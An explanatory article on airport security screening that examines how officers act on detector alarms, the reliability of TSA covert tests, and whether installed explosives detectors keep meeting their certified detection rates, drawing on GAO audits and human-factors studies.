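In a certification test, a bomb counts as detected once the machine raises an alarm. At an airport, an officer still has to believe the alarm and someone has to find the bomb. The certified detection rate therefore doesn't measure how often the checkpoint finds bombs.

### Following an alarm

The software in a cabin-bag scanner draws a frame on the X-ray image around anything it flags as a possible explosive. At many airports, an officer then has 15 seconds to clear the bag or, as with checked bags, send it for a search or trace test, according to *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025). GAO's *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019) lists pat-downs and chemical tests among the other ways to resolve an alarm at American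 checkpoints.

Suppose a machine detects 90 percent of bombs and officers uphold 70 percent of its true alarms. Then 63 percent of the bombs (0.90 × 0.70) go on to a search. If the search finds 90 percent of those, the checkpoint stops 57 percent of all the bombs. Out of 100 bombs, the machine misses 10, officers clear 27 by mistake and the search misses 6.

A better machine would not help much here, because most misses happen after the alarm. The checkpoint would stop 60 percent of bombs if the machine detected 95 percent instead of 90, but 65 percent if officers upheld 80 percent of true alarms instead of 70.

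Officers can also spot bombs that the machine misses, because at most checkpoints they look at the image of every cabin bag. If they spotted four of the 10 bombs that raised no alarm, 67 would reach the search instead of 63. A cabin-bag checkpoint can therefore do better or worse than its scanner. Where nobody looks at checked bags that raise no alarm, screening can do worse than the scanner but not better.

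Some airports skip the officer's judgement and search every bag that raises an alarm. In the example, this policy would stop 81 percent of the bombs, but officers would have to search many more harmless bags. Huegli and colleagues put the false alarm rate of modern C2 scanners at 6 to 20 percent and their detection rate at 75 to 90 percent. They expect CT scanners to bring false alarms below 5 percent, which would make this policy much easier to carry out.

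### When officers overrule a correct alarm

Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, gave 122 airport officers a simulated screening task and varied the reliability of the machine that helped them. Compliance, or how often officers upheld the machine's alarms, fell when a smaller share of the alarms was true. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. When the machine alarmed on 20 percent of harmless bags and only three in ten alarms were true, officers ignored about half of the true alarms on threats that were hard to recognise.

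*Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022), a later study by the same research group, tested what happens when passengers leave electronics in their bags. The researchers analysed the results of 98 officers, who each judged 384 images, 16 of which contained a simulated bomb inside an electronic device. One group of officers worked without a machine. The other two groups had a simulated detector that flagged 12 of the 16 bombs and raised 34 false alarms, and the researchers told these officers its error rates.

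| | Electronics screened separately | Electronics left in the bag |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms that officers upheld | 58% | 46% |
| False alarms that officers upheld | 13% | 8% |
| Unflagged bombs that officers found | 40% | 18% |
| All bombs found, calculated from these rates | 54% | 39% |

The machine alone flagged 75 percent of the bombs, more than the officers and the machine found together in either group. But when electronics were screened separately, officers who had the machine found more bombs than officers who worked without it. The officers also cleared about nine in ten false alarms, as airports want them to.

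Huegli and colleagues recommend searching every bag that raises an alarm. If officers still looked at all the images and spotted unflagged bombs at the same rates, staff would search 85 percent of the bags containing bombs when electronics were taken out of the bags, and about 80 percent when they were left in. Staff would also have to search 9 percent of harmless bags.

Officers did much better in the 2025 experiment. That detector also flagged 75 percent of the bombs, but officers found 90 to 93 percent, including most of those it had missed. Two likely reasons are that the bombs were easier to recognise and that 60 percent of the alarms were true, compared with 26 percent in the 2022 experiment. The experiments cannot show which mattered more.

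The 2025 experiment also found that officers were more likely to miss a knife when the detector flagged a harmless object in the same bag. Their knife detection rate was about eight percentage points lower in that condition. Officers may have stopped searching once they had dealt with the alarm. This is a practical reason for testers to record whether a machine located the explosive, as the National Academies requested in 1999.

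At a real airport, nearly every alarm is false, so an officer who cleared them all would almost always be right. The cry-wolf effect could therefore be stronger there than in any of these experiments, although the consequences officers face for clearing a real bomb could weaken it. Nobody has published a measurement of how often officers uphold true alarms on the job. Asking them whether they trust the machine would not replace that measurement, because in the 2022 experiment, officers' answers to a trust questionnaire had no significant relation to how often they upheld the machine's alarms.

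### Missing what rarely appears

Officers would miss some threats even without false alarms, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* credits Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues with the first studies of it in visual cognition. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of targets that appear in at most one image in ten.

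Real threats are much rarer than that, and a laboratory experiment with so few targets would need an enormous number of trials. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2013) used trials from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search bags for banned items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. With about 200 million trials, chance can't explain the difference. But the players were not trained officers, and their mistakes had no serious consequences.

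Even after training, officers miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare. Wolfe and colleagues gave newly trained checkpoint officers five sets of X-ray images. Threats were frequent in the fourth set and rare in the others. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the officers detected threats better in the fourth set and stayed better in the fifth. This suggests that seeing frequent threats for a while can help officers detect rare ones later, although ordinary practice may have contributed.

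*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews why people miss rare targets. When targets are rare, people become less willing to report one, so their hits and false alarms both fall. This is like raising a detector's threshold, although nobody has decided to raise it. People also look at fewer objects in each image and stop searching sooner. Lowering the threshold would not prevent the misses that occur because a screener never looked at the threat.

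The effect is hard to counter. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. The only one that worked was interrupting the search with bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but this also increased false alarms. Not every laboratory study has found that rarity alone causes high miss rates, and rarity can't account for all failures at airports. In the 2015 American covert tests, for example, the inspector general found that technology and procedures had failed as well as people.

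### Fictional threats in real bags

Many airports use threat image projection to make threats less rare for officers. The system inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag, usually in 1 to 4 percent of bags. After the officer responds, it reveals whether the image contained a fictional threat. If the officer found one, they check the bag's image again with the threat removed.

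Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that airports use threat image projection to give officers more threats to find, give them feedback and measure their performance. At many airports, under EU rules, an officer whose hit rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before screening again.

It was unclear whether these scores predict how well officers detect real objects until Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues compared them with covert tests in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. Their data came from a European airport whose scanners had no automatic explosives detection. Over four years, 728 officers there saw 1.2 million fictional threats. In 1,184 covert tests of X-ray screening, officers found 79 percent of the objects, a lower rate than for the fictional threats. An officer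 who scored one standard deviation higher on fictional threats had nearly 50 percent better odds of passing a covert test. The scores are therefore useful for comparing officers, but they overstate how many real threats the officers would find.

The 79 percent is also far better than the leaked American results, but the tests differed too much for a fair comparison. The airport ran its own tests, and the odds of detection in those that staff rated hardest were about an eighth of the odds in the easiest. If officers found 90 percent of objects in the easiest tests, they would find about 52 percent in the hardest. Staff reviewed their difficulty ratings after each test, so knowing the result may have influenced the ratings.

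An officer's score is unreliable unless it is based on many images. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fictional threats were enough for a rough comparison between officers. For decisions about an individual, such as mandatory retraining, they recommend higher reliability. The strictest level they considered required between 357 and 728 images per half-year, while the average officer saw 345.

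Some fictional threats also look fake. In the 2022 study, 51 officers rated a sample of 600 images, and 34 percent of the images showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene. The share was 65 percent when the threat appeared among loose items in a tray, but only 8 percent in a bag. Officers could in theory get good scores by learning to spot the flaws. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports a test with 83 officers that suggests this matters little. Removing threats at odd angles to the objects around them would have raised the airport's miss rate only from 11.7 to 12.8 percent.

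Officers' familiarity with the test images may matter more. Each of the two image libraries at the airport in Buser's study held about 1,000 images, and the airport replaced at least 10 percent of them each year. Hit rates rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell whether officers had become better at finding threats or had learned to recognise the images. Like a certification test, the library is a mostly fixed set that becomes less useful as people get to know it.

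Threat image projection also covers only one stage of the checkpoint. It does not test pat-downs or bag searches, and because a fictional threat never goes through the scanner, it cannot show whether the scanner would have detected a real one. Officers may even wrongly assume that a suspicious bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no fictional threat. Covert tests can cover all the stages, and afterwards TSA's testers ask the officers what contributed to the result.

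### Clearing bags without a human look

ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, notes that explosives detection systems can already clear checked bags without anyone seeing the image. Human screeners have had to check images of cabin bags partly because explosives software does not search for guns and knives.

Software that detects prohibited items can now clear cabin bags automatically too. ECAC listed the first such product, from SeeTrue, on 7 January 2026 and a second, from Smiths Detection, on 10 April. Bielby (2026) reported that the Smiths approval covers "alarm-only" screening, in which officers see only the images that raise an alarm. The Netherlands and Germany had approved the Smiths product earlier. *Beyond the Checkpoint*, from Canada's national screening authority, CATSA, describes tests of alarm-only screening at CATSA's own facility and plans for an airport trial.

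Under alarm-only screening, officers see only the images the machine flags, so nobody at the checkpoint can correct its misses. In the 2025 experiment, officers raised detection of bombs from the machine's 75 percent to more than 90 percent. Alarm-only screening would have limited them to 75 percent. But in the 2022 experiment, where the bombs were harder to recognise, officers added at most 10 percentage points by finding unflagged bombs and lost more than 30 by overruling true alarms. For such threats, searching every flagged bag would raise detection far more than having officers look at images of the others. A regulator therefore needs to know how well officers and machines detect each kind of threat before deciding whether officers should stop viewing unflagged images.

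Certification also has to cover more in alarm-only screening, which, according to SeeTrue, combines two certified programs, one for explosives and one for prohibited items. The second must detect everything that officers used to look for by eye. An officer may notice a strange object that is on no list, but software built to find defined items may not flag it, and then the bag goes through. The two programs' false alarms also add up. If each alarms on a different 5 percent of harmless bags, officers will have to resolve alarms on 10 percent of them.

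ECAC lists detectors based on laboratory tests, which do not show how often airport officers will uphold a true alarm. To measure that, regulators would need trials with working officers and realistic numbers of false alarms.

Alarm-only screening would make threats more common in the images officers see, but not common enough to remove the prevalence effect. If the software flags 90 percent of threats and 10 percent of harmless bags, threats become about nine times as common in those images. If one bag in a million contained a bomb, an officer would still see only about nine bombs in a million images.

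## How far can the results of covert tests be trusted?

A covert test only works if the staff don't know about it, which is hard to ensure when people who work at the airport run the test. TSA has unusually good evidence on how much this matters because two sets of its own testers ran the same tests for about two years.

### The same tests, run by two teams

In 2016 TSA's Security Operations office redesigned its covert tests of screening officers. Local teams, made up of TSA staff at the airport and people they recruited to pose as passengers, ran most of the tests. Every six months headquarters gave them a new set of scenarios, each describing a threat item and how to carry it. Six visiting headquarters teams repeated some of these scenarios at the larger airports. Their members, about 30 TSA employees from airports around the country, had more training in covert testing than the local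 testers.

If both kinds of team run the same scenarios, they should get similar detection rates. TSA set a limit, in percentage points, on the gap between the two rates. It generally treated a large gap as a sign that the local results were unreliable.

GAO compared the rates in its 2019 audit, using about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of fiscal 2018. For checked baggage, the rates agreed within TSA's limit. At checkpoints, officers found a larger share of threats, both in carry-on bags and on the tester's body, when local staff ran the tests. The gap exceeded TSA's limit in all three half-years. Because the government keeps both the rates and the limit secret, outsiders know the direction of the error but not its size.

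The gap appeared three times in a row across thousands of tests, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but GAO's method may have exaggerated it. The auditors counted local tests at all airports, including small ones that headquarters teams seldom visited. If officers at small airports are better at finding test items, the local average would be higher even if every test were properly secret. There is some reason to suspect they are better, because GAO found higher scores at smaller airports in a separate TSA programme that checked how officers followed procedures and dealt with passengers. TSA's own comparison used only the 120 or so airports that both kinds of team had tested. TSA officials still acknowledged a difference, though they said it had generally narrowed by early 2018.

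### How officers find out about a test

GAO's auditors watched 22 of these tests and learned how officers might have known about them. At one airport, the TSA official in charge of local testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests, and testing staff said this was routine. At another, an officer said colleagues often recognised a test because the local team always used the same bag. Officers passed every local test the auditors watched and failed many of the headquarters tests, but the auditors saw only three local tests.

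The test items also varied. TSA sent airports a standard kit with some of the materials, and about 80 local teams bought the rest and assembled the items. TSA officials said differences in assembly can make an item easier or harder to find. These differences make results less consistent, but they raise the average detection rate only if local teams tend to build easy items, whereas advance knowledge nearly always raises it.

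Even a modest number of leaks can inflate the measured detection rate. Suppose officers learn about one test in four beforehand and find every item in those tests. If the true detection rate is d, the measured rate will be 0.25 + 0.75d.

| True detection rate | Measured rate | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92.5% | 2.5 points |
| 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| 30% | 47.5% | 17.5 points |

Leaks improve a checkpoint's score more when the checkpoint is worse. The checked-baggage rates may have agreed because detection was already so high that leaks could barely raise the rate, or because advance knowledge helps less with checked bags, since officers usually don't see who brought them. The two kinds of team could also have made the same mistakes, so agreement alone does not prove either rate was right.

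Airport staff had reasons to want good results. By law, an officer who fails a covert test must retrain before doing that task again, which leaves the airport short of a screener. From fiscal 2018, TSA also included the gap between local and headquarters test results in its annual evaluations of the senior officials responsible for airports. An official could narrow the gap by making local tests more secret or by warning staff about a headquarters visit. TSA notified these officials before testing began, but GAO did not report that any of them had warned staff.

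Leaks have also come from headquarters. Defense Daily reports that an e-mail from Security Operations warned airports about covert testers and described them. The head of the office, who had not approved the message, tried to recall it within 14 minutes but never told the inspector general that the tests had been compromised.

### The contractor study of 2015

TSA already had evidence that local results were too favourable. Under its previous programme, local staff ran roughly 6,500 covert tests a year. Some airports reported much higher detection rates than others on the same tests, which made headquarters suspect that officers knew about the tests. In fiscal 2015, TSA hired a contractor to run the same kind of tests at 40 airports. GAO reported in 2016 that officers did worse in the contractor's tests, and that TSA concluded the earlier results had probably overstated their performance.

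Officers are unlikely to have got worse between the local tests and the contractor's later ones, because TSA had given about 98 percent of officers extra training by the end of fiscal 2015, shortly before the contractor finished its first round.

A more likely explanation is that officers recognised the local testers. TSA's *Covert Testing* says that the agency used its own staff and other government employees for these tests and never asked passengers to take part. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said it was hard to find people the officers didn't know. One small airport relied on new hires, members of the National Guard, and staff from the FAA and the FBI.

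The gap narrowed when the contractor continued testing for another six months, which TSA attributed to better communication with the airports about the contractor's findings. Under new guidance, local teams were then supposed to vary the times of their tests and not recruit testers from the airport being tested. The headquarters teams still found a gap at checkpoints in 2017 and 2018. Two different groups of outside testers had obtained lower detection rates than local testers did, which makes it hard to attribute either gap to chance.

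TSA nevertheless reported the local teams' detection rates every quarter to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal spending and performance. The budget office therefore received inflated checkpoint rates, even though TSA had lower ones from its headquarters teams. In October 2018, TSA told the office that it was reviewing the quality of these results and expected to have new performance measures by fiscal 2020.

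### Which attacks the tests covered

Even an accurate detection rate applies only to the attacks that testers tried. TSA's 2016 risk assessment included 20 scenarios in which attackers used the expedited lanes, where passengers TSA considers low-risk get lighter screening. GAO found that only one of the 30 scenarios Security Operations tested in fiscal 2017 involved an expedited lane. The threat items testers used at checkpoints also did not reflect those in the risk assessment.

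Officials in Security Operations told GAO that they chose scenarios mainly using professional judgement about which procedures officers tended to overlook, informed by earlier test results, news reports and requests from TSA's leaders. They wanted to cover the full range of screening procedures. They did not use TSA's formal risk assessments or work with intelligence agencies when choosing scenarios.

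That is a reasonable way to find gaps in training, but a poor way to measure security nationally. An officer could do well on most of the 30 scenarios and still be unprepared for the attacks TSA considered most serious.

In June 2019 testimony, GAO reported that TSA had begun using its risk assessments to help choose test scenarios. The more likely TSA considers an attack, the more often local teams now test it. This should bring the tests closer to the threats TSA expects. But if officers get little practice against an attack because TSA considers it unlikely, an adaptive attacker may find that attack more attractive.

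### Finding the cause of a failure

After each failure, testers in Security Operations' programme had to record one of three root causes: the officer did not know what to do, followed the procedure incorrectly, or did not give it enough importance.

Testers often had little basis for choosing a cause for a failure. GAO's auditors watched headquarters testers record the same cause for most of the failures they saw. Those testers all said they chose it by default after ruling out the other two. Records of all failures in fiscal 2017, from local and headquarters teams, also listed one cause more often than the others. The government did not let GAO publish which one.

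Nobody can tell from the records whether officers really fail mostly for one reason, because testers who choose that reason by default will produce the same pattern whatever the true causes are. A 2017 evaluation by the DHS Science and Technology Directorate had already found that testers were unclear about what the three causes meant. TSA started to write better guidance but had suspended the work by September 2018 because it was moving the programme to another office.

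A more basic limitation is that all three categories describe something wrong with the officer. None covers a poor X-ray image or a badly designed procedure, so managers who relied on them might order more training for a problem that training cannot fix.

In 2008 GAO criticised TSA's other testing office, Inspection, for not recording the causes of failures systematically. Officials replied that it is difficult to name one cause because a failure can have several. In TSA's *News & Happenings* (2008), the agency added that it typically recorded a more detailed explanation. Written explanations can describe a complicated failure better than a choice of three boxes, but they are harder to count and compare. A tester could combine the two by first recording what happened at each stage, then leaving the judgement about causes to someone who has seen many failures.

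### A better-designed test

Inspection tests machines and procedures as well as officers. It redesigned its tests in 2016, partly because some testers kept returning to the same airports, where officers might recognise them. It recruited specialists in statistics and engineering and adopted rules against several common sources of error, which GAO describes in its 2019 audit.

| Possible problem | Inspection's rule |
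|---|---|
| Officers recognise the testers | Testers may not return to an airport within a set period |
| Someone warns the officers beforehand | Testers notify the airport's senior TSA official only immediately before they begin |
| News of the test spreads between checkpoints | Testers go through several checkpoints at the same time and leave after the first round |
| Some test items are easier to find than others | Headquarters specialists build all the items and place them in the same way each time |
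| The chosen airports are not typical | Staff choose airports at random within selected size categories |
| Analysts leave out inconvenient results | Staff decide before testing which results to exclude |
| Readers overestimate the precision of a result | Reports give a confidence interval for each detection rate |

One of Inspection's rules excludes a result if the officer has faced the same test item before. Because staff set this rule in advance, they cannot invent a reason to drop a bad result later. Testers also record details such as the make of the X-ray machine and whether the officer stopped the belt to examine the bag. With enough tests, analysts can see at which stage threats get through and whether one type of machine does worse than another.

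In fiscal 2016, Inspection ran 280 tests of one scenario at larger airports. If the tests were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would extend at most about six percentage points on either side of the measured rate, compared with about 12 for a series of 70 tests. The real uncertainty is somewhat greater, as it was in the 2015 tests.

GAO concluded from limited evidence that this process had produced good information. Inspection had tested six scenarios in fiscal 2016 and 2017 but had finished analyzing only two. GAO's auditors watched just four of the tests, all at one airport. Careful analysis also takes time, and Inspection did not complete the two reports until July 2018, at least nine months after the tests.

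Covert test results are also easier to trust when separate groups of testers agree. According to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*, Roth told a House subcommittee that TSA's internal tests had shown failure rates similar to those his office found. That makes it less likely that his results came from an unusual choice of airports or a mistake by his auditors. But both groups worked for the government and may have looked for the same weaknesses.

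### What a repeated scenario leaves out

To estimate a detection rate, Inspection's testers must repeat the same scenario many times, so their covert tests are static, like certification. Testers also have limited time and many airports to visit, while an attacker can spend months preparing for one attempt.

Before the redesign, TSA's red team ran different tests at different airports, which, GAO noted in 2016, made it difficult to compare them. Standard scenarios solve that problem but leave testers less freedom to look for new weaknesses. TSA could let some testers search freely and have others repeat the most worrying attacks at randomly chosen airports to find out how common each weakness is.

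A drawback of random selection is that it shows how a typical airport performs, while an attacker with good information can choose a weak one. Airports can differ widely, as the FAA's 1986 tests showed. With only a few tests at each airport, Inspection can estimate the national rate fairly well and still be unable to identify the worst airports.

Inspection's results may also overstate or understate how well screening works in general. Its officials told GAO that they generally do not use limited resources to test weaknesses they already know well. That makes sense for finding new weaknesses, but attackers may prefer the known ones, and leaving those out makes screening look better. On the other hand, Inspection bases its scenarios on current intelligence about threats, so the scenarios may be harder to detect than what most attackers would try.

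### What TSA changed after 2019

TSA reviewed its covert tests and found neither the local nor the headquarters results reliable enough for national analysis, according to GAO's updates to the 2019 audit. The headquarters rates are probably closer to the truth, because officers were less likely to recognise the testers, but they are not accurate enough to show how far off the local rates were. TSA stopped using headquarters tests to check local ones in December 2018.

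In March 2020 TSA introduced Index Testing, in which it tests a selected group of airports under detailed common rules and tracks the detection rates for certain threat items over time. TSA also wants the process to help it understand why officers fail. Separately, TSA staff visited 20 of the largest airports in 2019 to collect good practices for local tests, then shared those practices on an internal website. HSToday lists covert testing among the areas in which DHS later carried out GAO's priority recommendations.

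An index is well suited to showing whether screening is getting better or worse, provided the tests stay equally difficult. But a rising detection rate could also mean that officers have learned to recognise the test items, as with threat image projection. TSA could check this by adding some new items in each round and comparing their detection rate with that of the old ones.

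## Does a certified detector stay good enough after it is installed?

If the detection rate in TSA's Index Testing fell from one year to the next, officers might have become less careful, but their machines might also have got worse. A certificate describes how a machine performed in a laboratory at one time, and it can go out of date in two ways. The machine can change and detect less than it used to. Or attackers can change their methods, so that a machine in perfect condition misses the new threat. (The European C3 scanners had a different problem, since the original tests had probably been too easy.)

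### What calibration checks

When GAO audited TSA in 2019, officials relied on certification before purchase and regular calibration of each installed unit. Calibration is a routine check that the machine works. For a checked-bag scanner, an officer sends through a test kit containing items of various densities and confirms that the screen displays them correctly. GAO concluded that neither certification nor calibration shows whether an installed unit still meets its detection requirements. To know that, TSA would need continuing verification, which means periodically measuring detection and comparing the result with the requirement.

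A detector can pass calibration and still detect too little. On the hypothetical detector from the National Research Council's 2004 study, harmless items score 10 on average and explosives score 15. Suppose the alarm threshold is 12 and the detector then deteriorates.

| Condition of the detector | Explosives missed | Harmless items that alarm |
|---|---|---|
| As certified | 2.3% | 9% |
| All readings one point too low | 9% | 2.3% |
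| Readings noisier (standard deviation of 2 instead of 1.5) | 7% | 16% |

A test object that normally scores 20 would set off the alarm in all three conditions. In the second, the miss rate has quadrupled, but staff would notice only fewer false alarms, which they would probably welcome. Real calibration measures more than one number, but GAO told Congress in October 2023 that a machine can still pass it after its detection has degraded.

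### Machines taken from airports

Laboratory tests in 2015 and 2016 showed that this had happened. After the inspector general's covert tests of 2015, DHS and TSA formed a team to deal with the weaknesses. DHS took some trace detectors and bottled liquid scanners from different airports, including units from every manufacturer, and sent them to the Transportation Security Laboratory. The laboratory tested the trace detectors on explosives chosen to cover the range they are supposed to find, and the liquid scanners on a variety of liquids and containers.

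Some units of both types no longer met the requirements for detecting certain explosives, for false alarms, or for both. One trace detector had a probability of detection far below the required rate. TSA officials blamed poor maintenance and said they had introduced better controls. GAO replied that TSA could not know how well these controls worked, because it did not test units after installing them.

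The public version omits the number of units tested and the number that failed, so nobody outside government can estimate what share of the fleet was affected. The laboratory also certifies a model rather than each machine, so some of the units that failed in 2016 may have been weak since they arrived.

Body scanners are much harder to move, and TSA had not assessed how well they detected threats since installing them. DHS OIG's *TSA Needs to Improve Monitoring of the Deployed Advanced Imaging Technology System* (2020) counted 962 of them at 340 airports. Officers calibrated each scanner before every shift with a test object, which showed it was working but did not measure its detection rate.

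TSA's covert tests did not fill this gap. Its Inspection office only sometimes included body scanners in its covert tests, and had not reviewed the scanners' detection standards as part of that testing for more than five years. Local covert tests checked whether officers could resolve a scanner's alarm. Even when a covert test failed, the cause often remained unclear, as the 2014 audit of checked baggage had found.

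### The disclosure at Boston Logan

In 2023, a TSA manager at Boston Logan airport alleged that body scanners there had failed to detect known threats during officers' training exercises, and that the airport's TSA leadership had not investigated the failures. The Office of Special Counsel referred the complaint to DHS. Its inspector general declined to investigate, so TSA investigated the complaint itself.

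In a redacted report, TSA (2024) found that the scanners had not failed. Officers had used a training aid meant for looking at and handling, and a government laboratory confirmed that the scanners were not designed to detect it. The investigators also found that the airport's leaders had responded properly by taking the scanners out of service, having them recalibrated and asking a technician to service them.

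The explanation is plausible, but TSA was investigating itself, and the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the technical details. The successful recalibration adds little evidence, because calibration does not measure detection. The investigation responded to the allegation but did not establish how well the scanners at Logan detect threats.

### A plan from 1998

The FAA certified a single unit of each model, and every later copy counted as certified too. In 1995, soon after certifying its first explosives detection system, the FAA asked the National Research Council how to make sure that those copies worked as well as the unit it had tested.

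Airports had a simple test for metal detectors, in which an inspector walked through with a gun or a replica. A few guns can represent all guns well enough for this test. But the National Research Council pointed out that a scanner must detect so many types and arrangements of explosives that one or even several cannot represent them.

The council's panel listed many reasons performance might drift, including software upgrades, repairs, parts from a new supplier, a move to another site and ageing. The first of its two remedies was configuration management, which means recording exactly what hardware and software each unit contains and assessing every change before making it. A typical scheme would sort changes into those likely to affect performance, those that might, and those that probably would not. The FAA, manufacturers and airlines would agree beforehand which changes required new tests.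 Outside auditors would check that everyone followed the procedures.

The second part was performance verification, which was needed because several small changes can add up to an unexpected loss of detection. In one of the two tests the panel proposed, an operator would send a standard test article through the machine at every change of shift and get a "go" or "no-go" result. The article would contain simulated explosives surrounded by materials like those in ordinary luggage, unlike a kit that measures only image properties. The FAA would validate the article against real threat materials on machines from at least two manufacturers before adopting it.

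The other test was more thorough. The FAA would assemble a secondary standard bag set, with simulated explosives in some of the bags, and run it through each model at the end of certification to get baseline rates. Testers could later take the same bags to an airport, run them through an installed unit and compare the results with the baseline. If the difference was no larger than chance would explain, they would consider the unit's performance verified.

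A portable test set has to be small, so its results are less precise. The National Research Council gave the example of 430 bags, a fifth of the roughly 2,150 in the certification set, which would make the standard error √5, or about 2.2, times as large. Suppose half of the 430 bags contain simulated explosives and the certified unit detects 90 percent of them. If the two runs are independent, a test at the usual 5 percent level would reveal a fall in the detection rate to 80 percent about nine times in ten, but a fall to 85 percent slightly less than half the time.

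*Tools for Ensuring Operational Performance*, a chapter of the same National Academies study, warned that neither part is effective without the other. Records cannot show that a component has worn out, and a test result is little help in finding a fault if nobody knows what has changed in the machine. Twenty-one years later, GAO found that TSA still had no process for verifying detection at airports.

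### Testing without live explosives

TSA officials gave GAO several reasons for this. They said that nothing required them to verify detection after installation, that they could not use live explosives in an airport, and that it was not feasible to send large machines such as body scanners back to a laboratory. They also argued that if one layer of security failed, others could still detect the threat.

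The first practical objection is sound, but it rules out only one kind of test. DHS OIG suggested using test articles made in a TSA laboratory, much as the 1998 panel had. Machines are also hard to move, but TSA could learn something by testing large units when it removes them from an airport anyway.

The argument from layers is weaker because officers often use trace detectors and bottled liquid scanners to check items that another machine has flagged. Those were the machines that had failed in the laboratory, so the backup was unreliable. GAO replied that TSA has limited resources and should make sure that each measure works.

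TSA eventually chose to examine the components in each machine's "detection chain" instead of measuring the detection rate directly. For a CT scanner, this mainly means testing image quality. The reasoning is that software does not wear out, so if it receives images as good as those in the certification test, it should detect explosives equally well. The method works in a terminal and needs no explosives, but it depends on knowing which image properties affect detection.

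TSA and GAO had already disagreed about this in air cargo screening. GAO's *Air Cargo Security* examined TSA's field trial of a CT scanner for small parcels, which ran from January 2020 to April 2021. TSA used the manufacturer's own test kit to compare image quality in the field with earlier laboratory results. But TSA had not independently confirmed that the kit captured every way performance could degrade, or collected the kit's numerical readings. TSA officials said the kit had been certified at the Transportation Security Laboratory, but the laboratory's officials said they do not certify test kits.

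According to HSToday, TSA insisted that the manufacturer's kit was sufficient. GAO accepted that the industry uses image quality tests for CT scanners, but wanted evidence that scanners that scored well on this kit also detected threats well. That seems reasonable, because a manufacturer's kit tends to cover only the faults the manufacturer has thought of. In November 2022 TSA said it was developing an independent kit for checked baggage and planned to use it for cargo too.

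GAO also argued in that dispute that variations in the false alarm rate can indicate a change in a machine's core performance. Airports could easily monitor this rate because they constantly scan harmless bags. If a scanner handles 4,000 bags a day and alarms on 10 percent, one day's results are enough to estimate the rate to within about one percentage point. A sudden drop would be a reason to test the unit. But the rate can also change because passengers pack differently from season to season, and a change in the rate does not show how much detection has changed.

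### Where the reviews stand

Under a policy adopted in April 2020, TSA first reviews a new technology within six to 12 months after it begins operating. A December 2023 revision called for later reviews every two to three years, although managers may change the interval with approval. GAO had recommended that TSA develop such a process, and it closed the recommendation as implemented.

GAO's recommendation to carry out that process is still open, with the status "partially addressed". By October 2023, TSA had assessed its checked-bag scanners using a national standard for image quality, which GAO called notable progress. The assessments also showed that TSA could test large machines where they were installed. GAO still doubted that the reviews collected enough data, and it found no specific plans for measuring how well body scanners and cabin-bag CT scanners detect threats.

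In 2020 TSA told the inspector general that it expected to have a monitoring plan for body scanners by the end of 2021. In February 2026 it reported that it had tested the image quality of installed body scanners and had a test plan for measuring degradation in CT scanners. It promised GAO the results. A decade after the laboratory found degraded machines, there is still no public figure for how many installed detectors meet their requirements.

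### New threats

Even a machine that works as well as on its first day can fall behind. These are some of the best-known changes in attackers' methods since 2001:

| Year | Threat that became public |
|---|---|
| 2001 | A bomb in a passenger's shoes |
| 2006 | Liquid explosives, in the plot against transatlantic flights |
| 2009 | A non-metallic bomb carried by a passenger |
| 2010 | Bombs in printer cartridges sent as air cargo |
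| 2017 | Explosives in laptops and other electronic devices |

The first four were attempted attacks or plots, and the last was a warning. According to GAO, US intelligence agencies confirmed in March 2017 that terrorist organisations could hide explosives this way.

The gaps between the five publicised cases, from one to seven years, are similar to the two to seven years that TSA needed to get from an approved detection standard to machines in airports, so attackers could adopt another method before TSA had finished responding to the last one. Five cases are too few to establish how often methods change, and intelligence agencies presumably know of others. TSA has stopped its annual assessments of emerging threats because relevant threats now appear more often and it processes intelligence continuously.

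Airports can counter some new attack methods without new machines. A scanner that detects an explosive in a suitcase may also detect it in a laptop, depending on what surrounds the explosive. Governments can also change the rules for passengers much faster than they can replace equipment, as Britain did with liquids in 2024. But such rules slow down checkpoints and have to stay in place until better machines arrive.

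### A fleet built to older standards

In August 2019, all of TSA's fully deployed screening machines met detection standards approved in 2012 or earlier. Trace detectors met a 2012 standard, and GAO's audit gives more detail on the other types.

| Machine | Approval of the standard it met | Newer standards |
|---|---|---|
| Bottled liquid scanners | December 2006 | 2012 and 2017: not put into effect |
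| CT scanners for checked bags | January 2010 | 2012: skipped; 2014: in progress; 2018: only part pursued |
| Older X-ray machines for cabin bags | April or December 2010, depending on the maker | 2012: skipped; 2014: in progress for one maker |
| Body scanners | October 2010 or January 2012, depending on the model | Two in 2016: not feasible with available technology |

The dates overstate the gap in some cases. According to TSA officials, bottled liquid scanners already had most of the capabilities in the 2017 standard, which TSA had written mainly to match its standards for other machines. The officials did not know why TSA had not put the 2012 standard into effect at the time, and no record explained the decision.

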